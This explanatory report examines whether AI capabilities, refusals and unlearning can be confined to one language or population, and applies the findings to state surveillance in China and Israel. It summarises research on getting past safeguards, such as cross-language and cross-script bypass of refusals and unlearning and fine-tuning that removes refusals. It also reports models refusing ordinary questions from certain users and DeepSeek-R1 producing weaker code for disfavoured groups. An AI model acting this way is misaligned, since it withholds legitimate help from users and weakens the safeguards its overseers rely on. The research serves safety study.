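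Haj Ahmed and colleagues tested the idea on another language family. They fine-tuned seven models on reading comprehension questions in Arabic, then tested them in three other Semitic languages (Hebrew, Amharic and Maltese) and three non-Semitic ones (Japanese, Korean and French). The largest model had 671 billion weights, far more than any in the other study. The average score of GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, rose from 45.3 to 78.8 percent. It gained 44 points in Hebrew and 22 in Amharic, but also 33 in French and 32 in Korean. After accounting for each model's score before training, the researchers found that scores rose about 8 points less in the Semitic languages than in the others.

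Much of this improvement came from learning how to answer the questions rather than from learning Arabic. GPT-OSS-120B improved even more, by 41 points, when the researchers skipped the training and let it write out its reasoning before answering, so it could evidently already understand the passages. Models that started with high scores barely changed, and one gained nothing on average.

The two studies disagree about whether related languages get an extra benefit. They used different tests and different language families, and Haj Ahmed and colleagues had only 100 questions per language, so the disagreement may be superficial. Both found that improvements reach unrelated languages, so the improvements can't be reliably confined to one language or family.

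### Skills carry over better than facts

One explanation for why fine-tuning in Arabic helps with Korean is that a language model converts text in any language into partly shared internal features, processes those, and converts the result back into words. In *The Interlingua Hypothesis*, Brinton, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) looked for such features in models that translate. Some components were among the most influential for translation in all 56 language pairs they examined. Disabling the top ten made translations worse and also lowered the models' scores on multiple-choice questions in a single language.

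They then tried to improve translation from Xhosa, a South African language, into English. They trained one version of a Llama model on Xhosa sentences paired with English translations, and another on ordinary text, mostly in Xhosa, with no translations. The second version improved 99 percent as much as the first. With a smaller model, the figure was 73 percent. Once the models had learned more Xhosa, they could apply the translation skill they already had.

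Training in English has similar effects in other languages. Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025), in *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments*, produced more than 1,000 fine-tuned models using only English data. The models that improved most on an English exam covering many academic subjects also tended to improve most on the Japanese and Chinese counterparts. The exam tests knowledge, but the training data was mostly general instructions, mathematics and code, so the models probably got better at using what they already knew.

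A study of games seems to suggest the opposite. In *Skill Issue*, Cheng, Gaber and colleagues (2026) had each of three small models play against itself, with the two sides receiving the game in different languages. They ran about half a million games, including tic-tac-toe and a simple form of poker, in eight languages. English was the strongest language on average for all three models, and Hebrew was consistently among the weakest. If language made no difference, the two sides would have been evenly matched.

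This is consistent with the fine-tuning results, because Cheng and colleagues measured how well an unchanged model uses its skills in each language, while the other experiments measured how much training improves those skills. Suppose fine-tuning raises a model's score from 80 to 90 percent in English and from 60 to 66 percent in Hebrew. The spillover ratio is 0.6, so most of the improvement carries over, but the gap between the languages grows from 20 points to 24.

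Such gaps are also a poor safeguard, because an operator can sometimes get around them without any training. One model that played tic-tac-toe badly in German recovered 89 percent of the difference between its weakest and strongest languages when it reasoned in English, with the game still presented in German. The gain was smaller in other games. Cheng and colleagues also cite earlier work in which models performed better after translating a text into English.

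Facts are harder to transfer between languages. *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning* (Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, partly funded the study. The researchers taught models from three families a set of facts, many about invented authors, in one of 27 languages at a time. They then measured the probability each model assigned to the correct answer in 174 combinations of language and script.

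That probability rose by an average of 0.82 in the training language. When the researchers changed the language of the question but kept the answer in the training language, it rose by 0.47, a spillover ratio of 0.57. When they changed the language of both, it rose by only 0.09, a ratio of 0.11.

The last figure probably exaggerates how much facts stay confined to the language they were learned in. Most of the 174 combinations involve languages with little text online, and a model that writes a language badly will give a low probability to any correct sentence in it. Transfer to more widely used languages can be much better. In one experiment in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), a model that learned facts in English scored 97 when questioned on them in English, 86 in German and 47 in Russian, but only 12 in the language where it did worst.

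Earlier research that Cheng and colleagues summarise may explain the difference. Even when a model gives the same fact correctly in two languages, it has often stored the fact separately for each. A skill such as comparing two statements can draw on features that many languages share, but a new fact may stay attached to the words in which the model learned it.

### What this means for monitoring

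Monitoring requires both skills and facts about the population being monitored. If an agency fine-tunes a model on Bengali posts to flag anger at the government, the model learns the skill of sorting posts by sentiment. It may also learn facts about one population, such as that a certain nickname means a certain minister, that a slang word is an insult, or that protests start in a particular square.

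The sorting skill would probably also improve the model on English or Spanish posts. Knowing the nickname and the square would help little there, because people elsewhere rarely write about them. Local knowledge is therefore more specific to one population, but withholding it would protect that population only weakly. An operator can supply names and slang in a written list, and for a widely used language, the model has probably already learned much of this knowledge from its original training data.

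This division also misplaces diasporas and bilingual speakers. A Bengali speaker in London may use the same nickname for the same minister. If she mentions it in an English post, the result depends on whether the model can use the fact when the text is in another language. A monitoring tool usually reports in one fixed language, whatever language the posts are in. That resembles the test in which Skow and colleagues changed only the language of the question, so the ratio of 0.57 may be a better guide here than 0.11.

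None of these studies tested a surveillance task, so applying their results to surveillance is inference. Most of the models were small, and most of the tests were multiple-choice, whereas a monitoring system has to handle jokes, misspellings and messages that mix languages. *XToM* (Chan, Yim and colleagues, 2025) comes closest. It uses stories and conversations, including negotiations, to test whether models can infer what people believe, want and intend. Models that understood the texts well in English, Chinese, German, French and Japanese still inferred mental states better in some of these languages than in others. The study compares existing models, so it does not show whether training in one language would improve this ability in the others.

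### Whether refusals carry over

A developer could also train the model to refuse certain requests, such as requests to profile a protected group. This leaves the capability in place but makes the model less likely to use it, and it helps only if the model refuses in every language.

Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026), in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, tested this with Llama models that other developers had altered so that they rarely refused. The larger model, with 70 billion parameters, initially gave harmful answers to 67.9 percent of harmful requests across twelve European languages. Refusal training in English alone cut the average to 5.1 percent. Almost no harmful answers remained in English, but the rate was still 13.5 percent in Slovak and 19.8 percent in Slovenian. Refusal training in all twelve languages cut the average to 0.5 percent.

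Refusals therefore carried over well, though not evenly. After English-only training, the smaller model, with 8 billion weights, did better than the larger one, giving harmful answers an average of 2.5 percent of the time. A larger model therefore does not guarantee that refusals carry over to more languages. Refusals also carried over into English. When Krasnodębska and colleagues trained the larger model in the other eleven languages, it gave harmful answers to only 2.4 percent of the English requests.

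Models may be less safe in languages with less training data. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reports that harmful requests in such languages are only weakly connected to the internal features that models use for safety in English. Rewriting the requests to suit the local culture did not close the gap. This evidence is correlational, but an experiment in *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) is consistent with it. Models were safer at the start in languages that shared more internal safety pathways with widely used languages, and they lost more of that safety when the researchers disabled the shared pathways.

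In these tests, the language is that of the person making the request, which for a monitoring tool is the analyst rather than the writer of the message. An American analyst can give instructions in English and attach a post in Bengali. Weak refusal in Slovenian is therefore better evidence of which operators could misuse the model than of which populations it protects.

Fine-tuning can also weaken refusals by accident. In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) trained six small models on 1,000 harmless examples, translated into nine languages, and then gave them 440 harmful requests. After training in Portuguese, one Gemma model complied with four times as many requests in Portuguese as before. Its compliance in English generally fell after training in other languages. A Llama model of similar size became more compliant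 in English whichever language it was trained in, while the smallest Qwen model mostly became less compliant.

These models had at most 4 billion weights, and larger ones may be more stable. Still, an agency that adapts a model to one language could make it refuse less often in that language, in English or in both. Hawkins and colleagues warn that safety tests in English alone would not be enough to detect this.

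### Whether removed facts stay removed

A developer can try to make a model lose chosen facts, which researchers call unlearning, instead of training it to refuse. Skow and colleagues applied three unlearning methods to the models they had taught. In the language used for unlearning, all three removed at least 97 percent of what the training had added. When both question and answer were in another language, removal reached 90 percent in only 18 to 71 percent of the other languages, depending on the method. In the language where removal was least effective, 26 to 75 percent of the original access remained.

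Even within one language, removing a fact in one alphabet could leave it almost intact in another. In one example, the researchers removed a fact using Hindi questions written in Latin letters. The probability of the correct answer to one such question fell from 0.54 to almost zero, but for the same question in the usual Hindi script it fell only from 0.98 to 0.96.

Other studies also find that removal is often incomplete. *Multilingual Amnesia* (2026) found that the effects of removal stayed mostly within one language, with some carry-over between similar languages such as English and French. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* links carry-over to a shared script, a shared language family and the amount of text in each language in the model's original training data.

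Better methods help unlearning carry over to other languages. According to *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models* (2026), unlearning in several languages at once carried over to another language better than unlearning in one, and was almost as effective as unlearning in that other language directly. In *μ²-Bench* (2026), a method designed for multilingual models ranked first on 86 percent of the measurements in languages left out of the unlearning, compared with 69 percent in the languages included. Skow and colleagues found that choosing the right three languages out of six reduced the access left in the other three by 8 to 27 percent, compared with an average choice.

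A developer removing one population's names and places from a model would therefore have to consider every language and script an operator might use to ask about them. Unlearning in all of them is expensive, and in experiments by Skow and colleagues it did more damage to facts the model was supposed to keep and to its ability to write in many languages.

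## Attempts to build a boundary into the model

Unlearning starts with a model that already has the unwanted knowledge. Developers training a new model can instead keep the material out of the training data, or confine what the model learns from it to a few weights and delete those afterwards. They can also leave the capability in place and train the model to refuse requests that name a protected group. Most of this research is meant to stop models from helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks, so it tests boundaries around subjects, and sometimes languages, rather than the boundary around a group of people that the lawmaker needs.

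### Leaving material out of training

Data filtering leaves chosen material out of a model's training. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) describes an attempt to build language models that understood biology but not medicine. A classifier marked the medical tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model processes), and the training skipped them. The largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, did about as well as guessing on two sets of medical exam questions but showed no noticeable loss in biology or other subjects. A model trained without the filter could have learned to predict medical text equally well with 1/7,000 of the computing power.

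Filtering out whole documents had a much weaker effect, a factor of about 30 instead of 7,000. One reason is that a model can learn from short passages in documents about something else. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some basic French from stray phrases in English documents. Similarly, a developer who removed every Bengali document would still leave the Bengali phrases quoted in English documents.

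Filters can also discard harmless material. According to *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025), one filter for hazardous biology caught 98 percent of the hazardous material, but more than half of what it flagged was harmless.

Some developers of biological models already rely on this safeguard. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that the makers of Evo 2, a DNA model, left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. The makers of ESM3-open, a protein model, left out a large set of viral proteins. Such filtering is practical because sequence databases usually record which organism each sequence comes from.

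### Setting weights aside

Whatever a filter misses can teach the whole model. Gradient routing tries to limit the damage. It is a form of training in which chosen data may change only a set-aside part of the model, which the developer can later switch off. Shilov and colleagues developed a version called selective gradient masking. They first used it to remove Spanish from a model of English and Spanish children's stories, in these steps:

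1. The developer reserves a few weights in each layer for Spanish. In this model they were one of 32 attention heads, the components that relate words to one another, and 64 of 2,048 units in another part of the layer.
2. On text labelled as Spanish, the whole model makes its predictions, and the training software calculates how each weight should change. It then cancels the changes to all but the reserved weights.
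3. On text labelled as English, the software switches the reserved weights off, so that the rest of the model learns to work without them.
4. On unlabelled text, training proceeds as usual and any weight may change.
5. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

The model had 64 million weights and trained on 1.2 billion tokens. The second step had one exception. Text in both languages could change the table that converts tokens into numbers, because Spanish uses many tokens that English does not.

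The researchers left some of the Spanish unlabelled to imitate an imperfect classifier. With 20 percent of it unlabelled, 144 million Spanish tokens could change any weight in the model. After the reserved weights were set to zero, the model predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. So less than 1 percent of the unlabelled material had leaked into the rest of the model, whereas a filter that missed the same text would have let the model train on all of it. This is probably because labelled Spanish trains the reserved weights to handle Spanish, and unlabelled Spanish then mostly changes those same weights. Leakage also fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights. However, the method made the model slightly worse at English than filtering did.

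This boundary held much better than the cross-language results from fine-tuning would suggest. Fine-tuning in one language helps in others that the model can already read, but this model had hardly learned to read Spanish outside the reserved weights. Developers can therefore keep a language out if they plan for it from the start. This would still restrict the model by language rather than by population.

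In a second, more realistic experiment, Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and tried to remove its knowledge of biology, which made up 3.7 percent of the text. Wikipedia's own classification software labeled the articles, and articles on other subjects could also contain biology. For comparison, the researchers trained one model without the biology articles and another that also left out articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. At any given level of general knowledge, the model with masking was worse at biology than both filtered models. It also kept more knowledge of the related subjects than the more strictly filtered model. Masking required about 5 percent more computing power.

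Deleting weights would achieve little if the model's owner could quickly restore what they did. The researchers therefore fine-tuned each model on an equal mix of biology and other text until it predicted biology as well as a model that had trained on everything. They included a model treated with RMU, a common unlearning method that disrupts a finished model's internal response to the target material:

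| Method | Biology tokens needed to relearn |
|---|---|
| RMU, applied after training | 13 million |
| Filter for biology articles only | 85 million |
| Filter for biology and related subjects | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 92 million |

Relearning took seven times as much text after masking as after unlearning. The original training text held only about 137 million tokens of biology, so the 92 million needed after masking is not far from what learning the subject from scratch would take. That is about the best result such a method can achieve.

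Needing that much data would deter some people more than others. Someone who wants to build a biological weapon may struggle to find the right texts, but an agency that monitors a population collects that population's messages every day. At 30 tokens a message, 92 million tokens is about three million messages. The figure would be different for a larger model, but the agency would still have the data.

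### Switchable modules

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended gradient routing to several subjects at once. Their method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), adds small modules to each layer of the model, one for each restricted subject. The output of a GRAM layer is:

*h*out = *m*₁*E*₁(*h*in) + *m*₂*E*₂(*h*in) + … + *m*N*E*N(*h*in)

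Here *h*in is the list of numbers that enters the layer, *E*₁ is the core block that handles general material, and *E*₂ to *E*N are the modules. Each *m* is a switch (1 for on, 0 for off), and the core's is always on. To remove virology, the operator sets the virology module's switch to 0 in every layer.

During training on virology text, the core and the virology module are both active. The module always learns from the text, but the core learns from it only part of the time (half the time in the main experiment). The core also trains on general text, occasionally with one random module switched on, so that it works properly whichever modules are active.

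Each combination of switch settings gives a capability profile, the set of things the model can do for a particular user. Four modules allow 16 profiles from one training run, whereas data filtering would require a separate model for each profile.

The main experiment used a model with 800 million weights and modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a relatively rare programming language. Roland and colleagues compared it with five filtered models, one trained on general text alone and four that each added one of the subjects. GRAM closely matched the filtered models on both the subjects it was meant to keep and those it was meant to lose, using a fifth of the training compute.

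Each model's score was a compute ratio, the fraction of its training that an ordinary model needed to do equally well. The ratio would be 1 for a perfectly retained subject and 0 for a perfectly removed one. In an earlier experiment with children's stories, GRAM scored 0.95 on the topics it kept, compared with 0.96 for filtering. But removed topics scored well above 0. On stories about deadlines, GRAM scored 0.61 with its deadline module off, and a model that had never trained on such stories scored 0.65.

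Those scores are high because the models had learned most of what they needed from stories about other topics. Neither method can prevent this spillover, since the ability comes from material the developer wants the model to learn. Setting weights aside can hold back only what is specific to the target. If most of what a model needs to read one population's messages or recognise its faces can also be learned from other people's data, the module for that population will contain little of the ability.

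Separation improved with model size for the specialised subjects. Roland and colleagues trained models with 50 million to 5 billion weights, and the larger models fell further behind ordinary ones on the subjects they were meant to lose. The researchers think larger models learn more subject-specific material that general text can't supply. GRAM's results were close to those of filtering at every size, although its score on virology, which it was meant to keep, was unexpectedly high at 5 billion weights. The researchers ran the two largest sizes only once.

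GRAM's main advantage over filtering appears when labels are missing. With only half the training data labelled, GRAM scored 0.60 on the removed subjects and filtering scored 0.85 (lower is better). Neither method would do much to stop a buyer from restoring a missing subject. In one comparison, the researchers trained a model on general text alone, then fine-tuned a small add-on, called an adapter, for each subject on about 40 million tokens of source text. The adapters did roughly as well as GRAM's modules on the subjects they added. An agency that received a model without some module could train a replacement the same way.

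Both methods require planning before training starts. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) adapts the idea to finished models built partly from interchangeable blocks called experts. Its method freezes the shared weights, trains new hazardous knowledge into a few target experts, and trains the other experts to work without them. The developer can then remove the target experts.

### Removing a capability after training

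Most agencies would start with a finished model. *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (Proud and Fram, 2026), a November study from the AI company Reflection, tested methods for removing a capability from such a model. None met all three requirements: removing the capability, withstanding an attack by the model's owner, and leaving neighbouring skills intact.

In one test, the researchers trained a model with 8 billion weights to refuse 159 geography questions, such as what the capital of Canada is, and it refused them all. They then took candidate answers from a weaker model and measured how strongly the first model leaned towards "yes" for each. When the right answer was among the candidates, the first model ranked it highest 91 percent of the time, compared with 96 percent for the same model without the refusal training. The knowledge was clearly still in the model, although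 an attacker would have gained nothing in this test, because the weaker model's own answers were right about as often overall as those chosen by this method.

The researchers also tried to remove the model's ability to program in Perl without doing much harm to its programming in Python and Bash. Edits to a single layer cut Perl performance by more than half and stayed within the damage limits in all five runs, but training on eight examples then restored at least half of what each model had lost. Edits to all 36 layers were hard to control. In one run, the share of Perl problems solved fell from 46 to 11 percent in six training steps. When the researchers tried to stop such edits at the right moment, three of five runs damaged Bash before reaching the target for Perl. After they added Bash to the material the model was supposed to keep, all five new runs damaged Bash first.

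Proud and Fram also found that saving the model in a lower-precision format commonly used for releases could weaken gentle edits. An inspector would therefore have to test the exact version that an agency runs.

The experiments used small models and harmless stand-ins for dangerous skills, and better methods may come. The damage to Bash is the most worrying result for a boundary between populations. Perl and Bash are languages with different rules, yet the edits could not reliably separate them. Two groups of people who look and speak alike would probably be harder to separate.

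### Keeping what a model learns narrow

The lawmaker wants a tool that fails on everyone else, which is more than any of these methods attempts. Non-transferable learning does attempt it. As Hong, Xiang and Liu (2025) explain in *Toward Robust Non-Transferable Learning*, developers usually train a model to make the following quantity as small as possible:

error on permitted data − λ × error on blocked data

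The minus sign rewards the model for mistakes on the blocked data, and λ sets how much those mistakes count. If the developer has no examples of what to block, software can create altered versions of the permitted data to use instead.

A built-in boundary can work very well at first. In the strongest example in *Non-Transferable Learning* (2021), a model that read handwritten digits in one collection of images would normally have read 97.0 percent correctly in another. After training to restrict it to the first collection, it read 14.7 percent correctly in the second, close to the 10 percent or so expected from guessing. Another version worked only if the image contained a particular patch, which served as a password.

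The block is fragile, however. Hong and colleagues describe an attack that destroyed it by fine-tuning the model on less than 10 percent of the permitted data and none of the blocked data. If the same held for faces, an agency could restore the tool's accuracy on protected people using only photographs of people it was allowed to target. In the survey's own tests, five methods were also too weak against later fine-tuning. Most of this research uses simple image collections in which the permitted and blocked pictures look different.

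Narrow fine-tuning can also unintentionally make a model worse at other tasks. *The Illusion of Expertise* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) examined models that answer questions about images. One scored 55.0 percent on a general test before other developers fine-tuned it on biomedical data and 34.7 percent afterward. Similar training on food or satellite images lowered its score by less than three points. The larger drop leaves open the possibility that fine-tuning a face recognition model on one group would damage its performance on others.

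But much of that loss was easy to undo. The fine-tuning had added a nearly constant shift to the model's internal numbers, which was present even when the image was blank. Zeng and colleagues recovered 54 percent of the lost score by subtracting part of this shift while the model ran, without retraining it. The correction worked nearly as well on a second family of models but hardly at all on a third. An owner who wanted the tool to work on everyone could try the same correction, or avoid most of the shift with a small change to the training.

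Tendencies spread between subjects as well as abilities. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues, 2026), another November paper, describes what happened when researchers trained five models to give unsafe advice on one subject, such as medicine, and then asked them about others, such as home repairs. The more often a model gave unsafe advice on the first subject, the more often it did so on the second, roughly according to this equation:

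Φ⁻¹(rate on the new subject) ≈ α + β × Φ⁻¹(rate on the training subject)

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so 50 percent becomes 0 and 84 percent becomes about 1. The slope β measures how strongly the trait carries over from one subject to the other. For each pair of subjects, different models mostly fell near the same line. Changing the learning rate, the length of training or other common settings mainly moved a model along that line, so a developer who used them to limit the trait on other subjects would also weaken it on the subject where they wanted it.

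The choice of layers made more difference. The slope for home repairs was 0.63 when Mukherjee and colleagues trained only the first three layers on medical advice, and 0.37 when they trained only the last three. Late-layer training reduced the spread of unsafe advice across all ten pairs of subjects. It did nothing to contain sycophancy, the habit of flattering the user, which appeared almost as often on new subjects as on the one used for training. A developer who trains a model to treat one group's messages as suspicious therefore can't assume that the model will treat only that group's messages this way. The spread may depend on the trait, and the developer would have to measure it.

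### Models that already treat groups differently

Models already behave differently towards different groups, often without any sign that their developers intended it. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (Khorramrouz and Levy, 2025) tested three models from 2024 on 800 requests for harmful text from an existing dataset, such as one for an essay arguing that a group's members should not hold important jobs. Each request was repeated for 41 groups, with only the group's name changed. All three models refused requests about Mexicans unusually often and requests about Americans, Canadians and French people unusually rarely. Among religious groups, Jews and Muslims had the highest refusal rates.

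A developer could create such a difference on purpose, so that a model refused to profile Americans but agreed to profile others. This would work only if the request revealed who the target was. An analyst could paste in a message and ask whether its writer is angry at the government without mentioning a nationality. Khorramrouz and Levy found an indirect way to get models to comply with requests the models had refused. An owner can also train the refusals away. Proud and Fram needed at most eight steps of fine-tuning to cut refusals to 20 percent or less in all six models they attacked, including three that had received extra protection against a different attack.

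Other studies vary the user instead of the person being discussed. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) put a short biography of the user before each test question. Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's strongest model, refused almost 11 percent of questions from less educated foreign users who were not native English speakers, compared with 3.6 percent with no biography. It refused to answer questions on topics such as nuclear power and anatomy for less educated users from Iran or Russia, but answered the same questions correctly for other users.

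Nationality alone explains little of this. Among highly educated users, GPT-4 and Llama 3 showed essentially no differences by country. Claude did worse for Iranians but better than its baseline for Chinese users. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that the models picked up prejudices from their training data, or that human raters had rewarded answers that confirmed their own beliefs. The researchers also warn that some of their invented biographies were caricatures, which may have exaggerated the results.

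These models are old, but the behaviour has appeared elsewhere. *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans* (2024) found that refusals varied with the age, gender and ethnicity that users declared. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) identified 706 prompts that a model completed for some user identities and refused for others. Some were harmless, such as the opening words of a sentence about the history of anarchism.

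CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports tests of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model. CrowdStrike, an American security company, paired 50 programming tasks with 121 descriptions of the customer and gave the model each pairing five times. The code had severe vulnerabilities 19 percent of the time when no customer was described, and 27.2 percent of the time when it was for an industrial control system in Tibet. When the customer was Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China has banned, the model refused 45 percent of the time.

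Press coverage two months earlier had given larger numbers. Tom's Hardware reported flaws in 42.1 percent of code for the Islamic State, and The Decoder gave a baseline of 23 percent. CrowdStrike's account explains its method but does not repeat the Islamic State figure, so the Tibet comparison is safer to use. Even that comparison relies on a language model to grade the code, and the model's grades were 91 percent accurate on 85 responses that a person had also graded. With 121 descriptions, a few would stand out by chance, although CrowdStrike reports that several differences were statistically significant. No independent group appears to have repeated the test.

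It is also unclear why the code was worse. CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained its model to sabotage anyone. Chinese law requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and training the model to comply may have taught it to associate certain names with bad things, which then made its code worse. The Decoder mentions programmed instructions as another possibility. The test does not rule out a simpler explanation, that the training data linked some of these places with poorer code.

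Whatever the cause, DeepSeek-R1 had not lost the ability to write the programs. CrowdStrike found that its reasoning sometimes contained a detailed plan for the program before the model refused to help Falun Gong. The difference also depended on the prompt, so a programmer in Tibet who did not mention Tibet would have got the ordinary code.

### From subjects to populations

Filtering and gradient routing both begin with labels. Software can usually label a text as Spanish or medical, but not by the writer's citizenship. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (2026) warns that even the language of a question does not reliably show which country's rules apply to the person asking.

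A government could supply the missing labels, at least for faces, because it holds passport photographs of its citizens and visa photographs of many foreigners. It could give both sets to a developer, with every image correctly labelled. During training, the developer would let the citizens' photographs change only a reserved part of the model, and would then set that part to zero.

The tool would probably still recognise citizens, because face recognition works on people who were not in the training data, and the remaining weights would have learned from foreigners' faces, including those of people with the same ancestry as many citizens. This case resembles the stories about deadlines, except that even less is specific to the excluded group. Gradient routing would also no longer tolerate missing labels. Unlabelled Spanish mostly changed the weights reserved for Spanish because it resembled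 the labelled Spanish, but an unlabelled photograph of a citizen looks like a photograph of anyone else.

A reserved module could more plausibly hold facts about particular people, such as which name belongs to which face. Switching it off would then make those facts unavailable to the model. But the module would just be another form of gallery, and one that is harder to update. A clerk could correct an ordinary gallery in a minute, but if someone became a citizen the day after training, the developer would have to retrain the model to put that person on the right side of the boundary.

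These methods work better for a government that wants to limit surveillance to an ethnic or linguistic minority, because software can detect a script, a dialect or, less reliably, an appearance. A developer could put knowledge of one minority's dialect and slang into a module and switch it on only for that government's police. This would restrict the capability by population, but the restriction would be used to target the minority. The module would also work on people across the border who speak the same dialect.

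Even a perfect module controls only who can use a capability. Roland and colleagues designed GRAM for access control, with different users getting different profiles of the same model. A company that runs the model on its own servers can decide which modules each customer gets, but it gives the customer that control if it hands over the complete model. The company could delete a module before delivery, but the customer could train a replacement or supply the missing facts in a prompt. Shilov and colleagues expect their method, like data filtering, to be vulnerable to the second tactic.

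The switch is also too coarse for the lawmaker. It could stop an immigration agency from reading any Spanish, but it could not let the agency read a visa applicant's Spanish while blocking a citizen's. To do that, the system would have to look up each writer's status before setting the switch, and a rule that discarded citizens' messages would then work just as well. A law or contract would still have to specify whom the switch's operator may watch.

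Nobody seems to have run the experiment that would test the lawmaker's condition directly. It would compare two groups who share a language and an appearance but differ in legal status, such as citizens and non-citizens from the same immigrant community. Researchers would train a model with one group's data confined to reserved weights, set those weights to zero, and measure how well the model performed on new people from each group. As a control, they would repeat this with randomly assigned labels. If the real labels worked no better than random ones, legal status would have given the model nothing to separate. If they worked better, the researchers would have to check that the model had not just learned to tell passport photographs from visa photographs.

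## Surveillance systems built for one population

Governments have aimed surveillance systems at particular populations without running any such experiment. Public reports on these systems show what the builders had to add for one population and, in some cases, who else the system could then watch. The reports contain no before-and-after scores, so nobody can calculate a spillover ratio from them.

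### Minority languages in China

China's online censorship relies on AI filters that work mostly in Chinese. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, December 2025) reported that commercial Chinese models, including DeepSeek's, were poor at Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean, so the filters missed what millions of people wrote. The researchers work at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank, and the Human Rights Foundation paid for the study. They blame the market, since a company would earn little from an expensive model for such small groups. China has about 12 million Uyghurs, 6 million Tibetans, 6 million Mongolians and 1.7 million Koreans. Together they make up less than 2 percent of the population, and some of them do not speak or read their group's language.

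Ryan and colleagues give no test scores for this gap, and their explanation fits Korean poorly, because South Korea produces plenty of Korean text and has its own commercial models. They also mention a 2025 DeepSeek-based government service platform for the border city of Khorgos that can respond in Uyghur and Kazakh. But answering a routine question about a permit is easier than detecting a veiled complaint, so a model could do the first well and still be bad at censorship.

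The state funded minority-language software that companies had not built. In 2019 and 2020 a government translation bureau developed speech recognition and translation software for seven minority languages. In 2023 the Ministry of Education set up a national laboratory for "ethnic language intelligent analysis and security governance" at Minzu University of China in Beijing. The laboratory develops language models in Mongolian, Tibetan, Uyghur and Korean, and one of its main research areas is using them to analyse public opinion. It also organised six regional universities, in Xinjiang, Inner Mongolia and elsewhere, to share language data. According to its website, the research should lead to a "public-opinion prevention and control platform" that tracks topics, assesses sentiment and issues early warnings.

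These documents establish the funding, the research and its purpose, but not that the platform is finished. Ryan and colleagues say that the government is developing such systems and in some cases testing them, but they call their evidence partial because China discloses so little. Ryan went further in a March 2026 CIVICUS interview, *The State Is Using Generative AI to Engineer Reality Through Informational Gaslighting*, describing the platforms as already scanning Tibetan and Uyghur material.

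The laboratory says it collects internet information from China's minority regions and from countries along the Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure programme, and it proposes the same analysis for both. Ryan and colleagues infer that one purpose is to monitor people abroad who speak these languages. The passage they quote does not mention diasporas, but the inference is reasonable, since more than a million Uyghur speakers live in Central Asia and Turkey, and Tibetan speakers live in India and Nepal. The laboratory also works on Kazakh, which has almost 2 million speakers in China and about 13 million in Kazakhstan and its other neighbours. A Kazakh monitoring model would cover more than six times as many people outside China as inside it.

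The case supports both sides on whether a capability can be limited to one population. If Ryan and colleagues are right about the gap, general progress in Chinese AI had not closed it, and the state had to spend years gathering data and paying specialists. That fits the fine-tuning experiments, in which Bengali and Hindi gained least from training in other languages. A developer who refuses to build a Uyghur model therefore withholds something useful to the censors, at least for a while.

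But a model that can read a Uyghur post from Ürümqi can also read one from Istanbul, because the new capability is specific to a language that people speak on both sides of the border. Collecting messages may still be harder abroad. Chinese authorities can order a domestic platform to hand over private messages, but on a foreign platform they may have to rely on public posts or hack in.

Researchers can also apply their methods to unrelated languages. Ryan and colleagues describe Zhang Huaping, a computer scientist at the Beijing Institute of Technology who developed minority-language processing and opinion analysis that supported the crackdown in Xinjiang. He now works on monitoring for Belt and Road countries. In 2021 he listed Uyghur, Tibetan, Cantonese, Hindi, Burmese and Indonesian as languages for such analysis. A Uyghur model would not help much with Burmese, but a team that has built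 one knows how to start building a Burmese model. Ryan and colleagues call this only a potential link, and they don't show that Zhang's group has deployed anything abroad.

### Spoken Arabic in the Israeli army's model

The Israeli army reportedly ran into a similar gap within a single language. +972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians*, a joint investigation with the Hebrew news site Local Call and the Guardian, cites three Israeli security sources who said that Unit 8200, the army's electronic intelligence unit, was building its own large language model. The unit was still training it in the second half of 2024. Chaked Roger Joseph Sayedoff, an intelligence officer who presented himself as the project's leader, had already described the work at a conference in Tel Aviv.

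Sayedoff said that existing models could process standard Arabic, the language of news and official documents, but not the dialects people speak. A security source explained that the internet has too little spoken Arabic to train a model that can process the dialects. The unit also had Palestinians' conversations, which it intercepts on a large scale in the occupied territories. Even a call telling someone to come outside a school was useful as training data, though it had no intelligence value. According to one source, the training set contained 100 billion words, some of them from this surveillance.

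The unit got its expertise by recruiting reservists who worked on language models at companies such as Google, Meta and Microsoft after the Hamas attack of October 2023. Ori Goshen, the joint head of the Israeli company AI21 Labs, confirmed that some of his employees took part during reserve duty. OpenAI refused to give the unit direct access to its model. The army later used OpenAI's technology through Microsoft, which has since withdrawn some services from an Israeli military unit.

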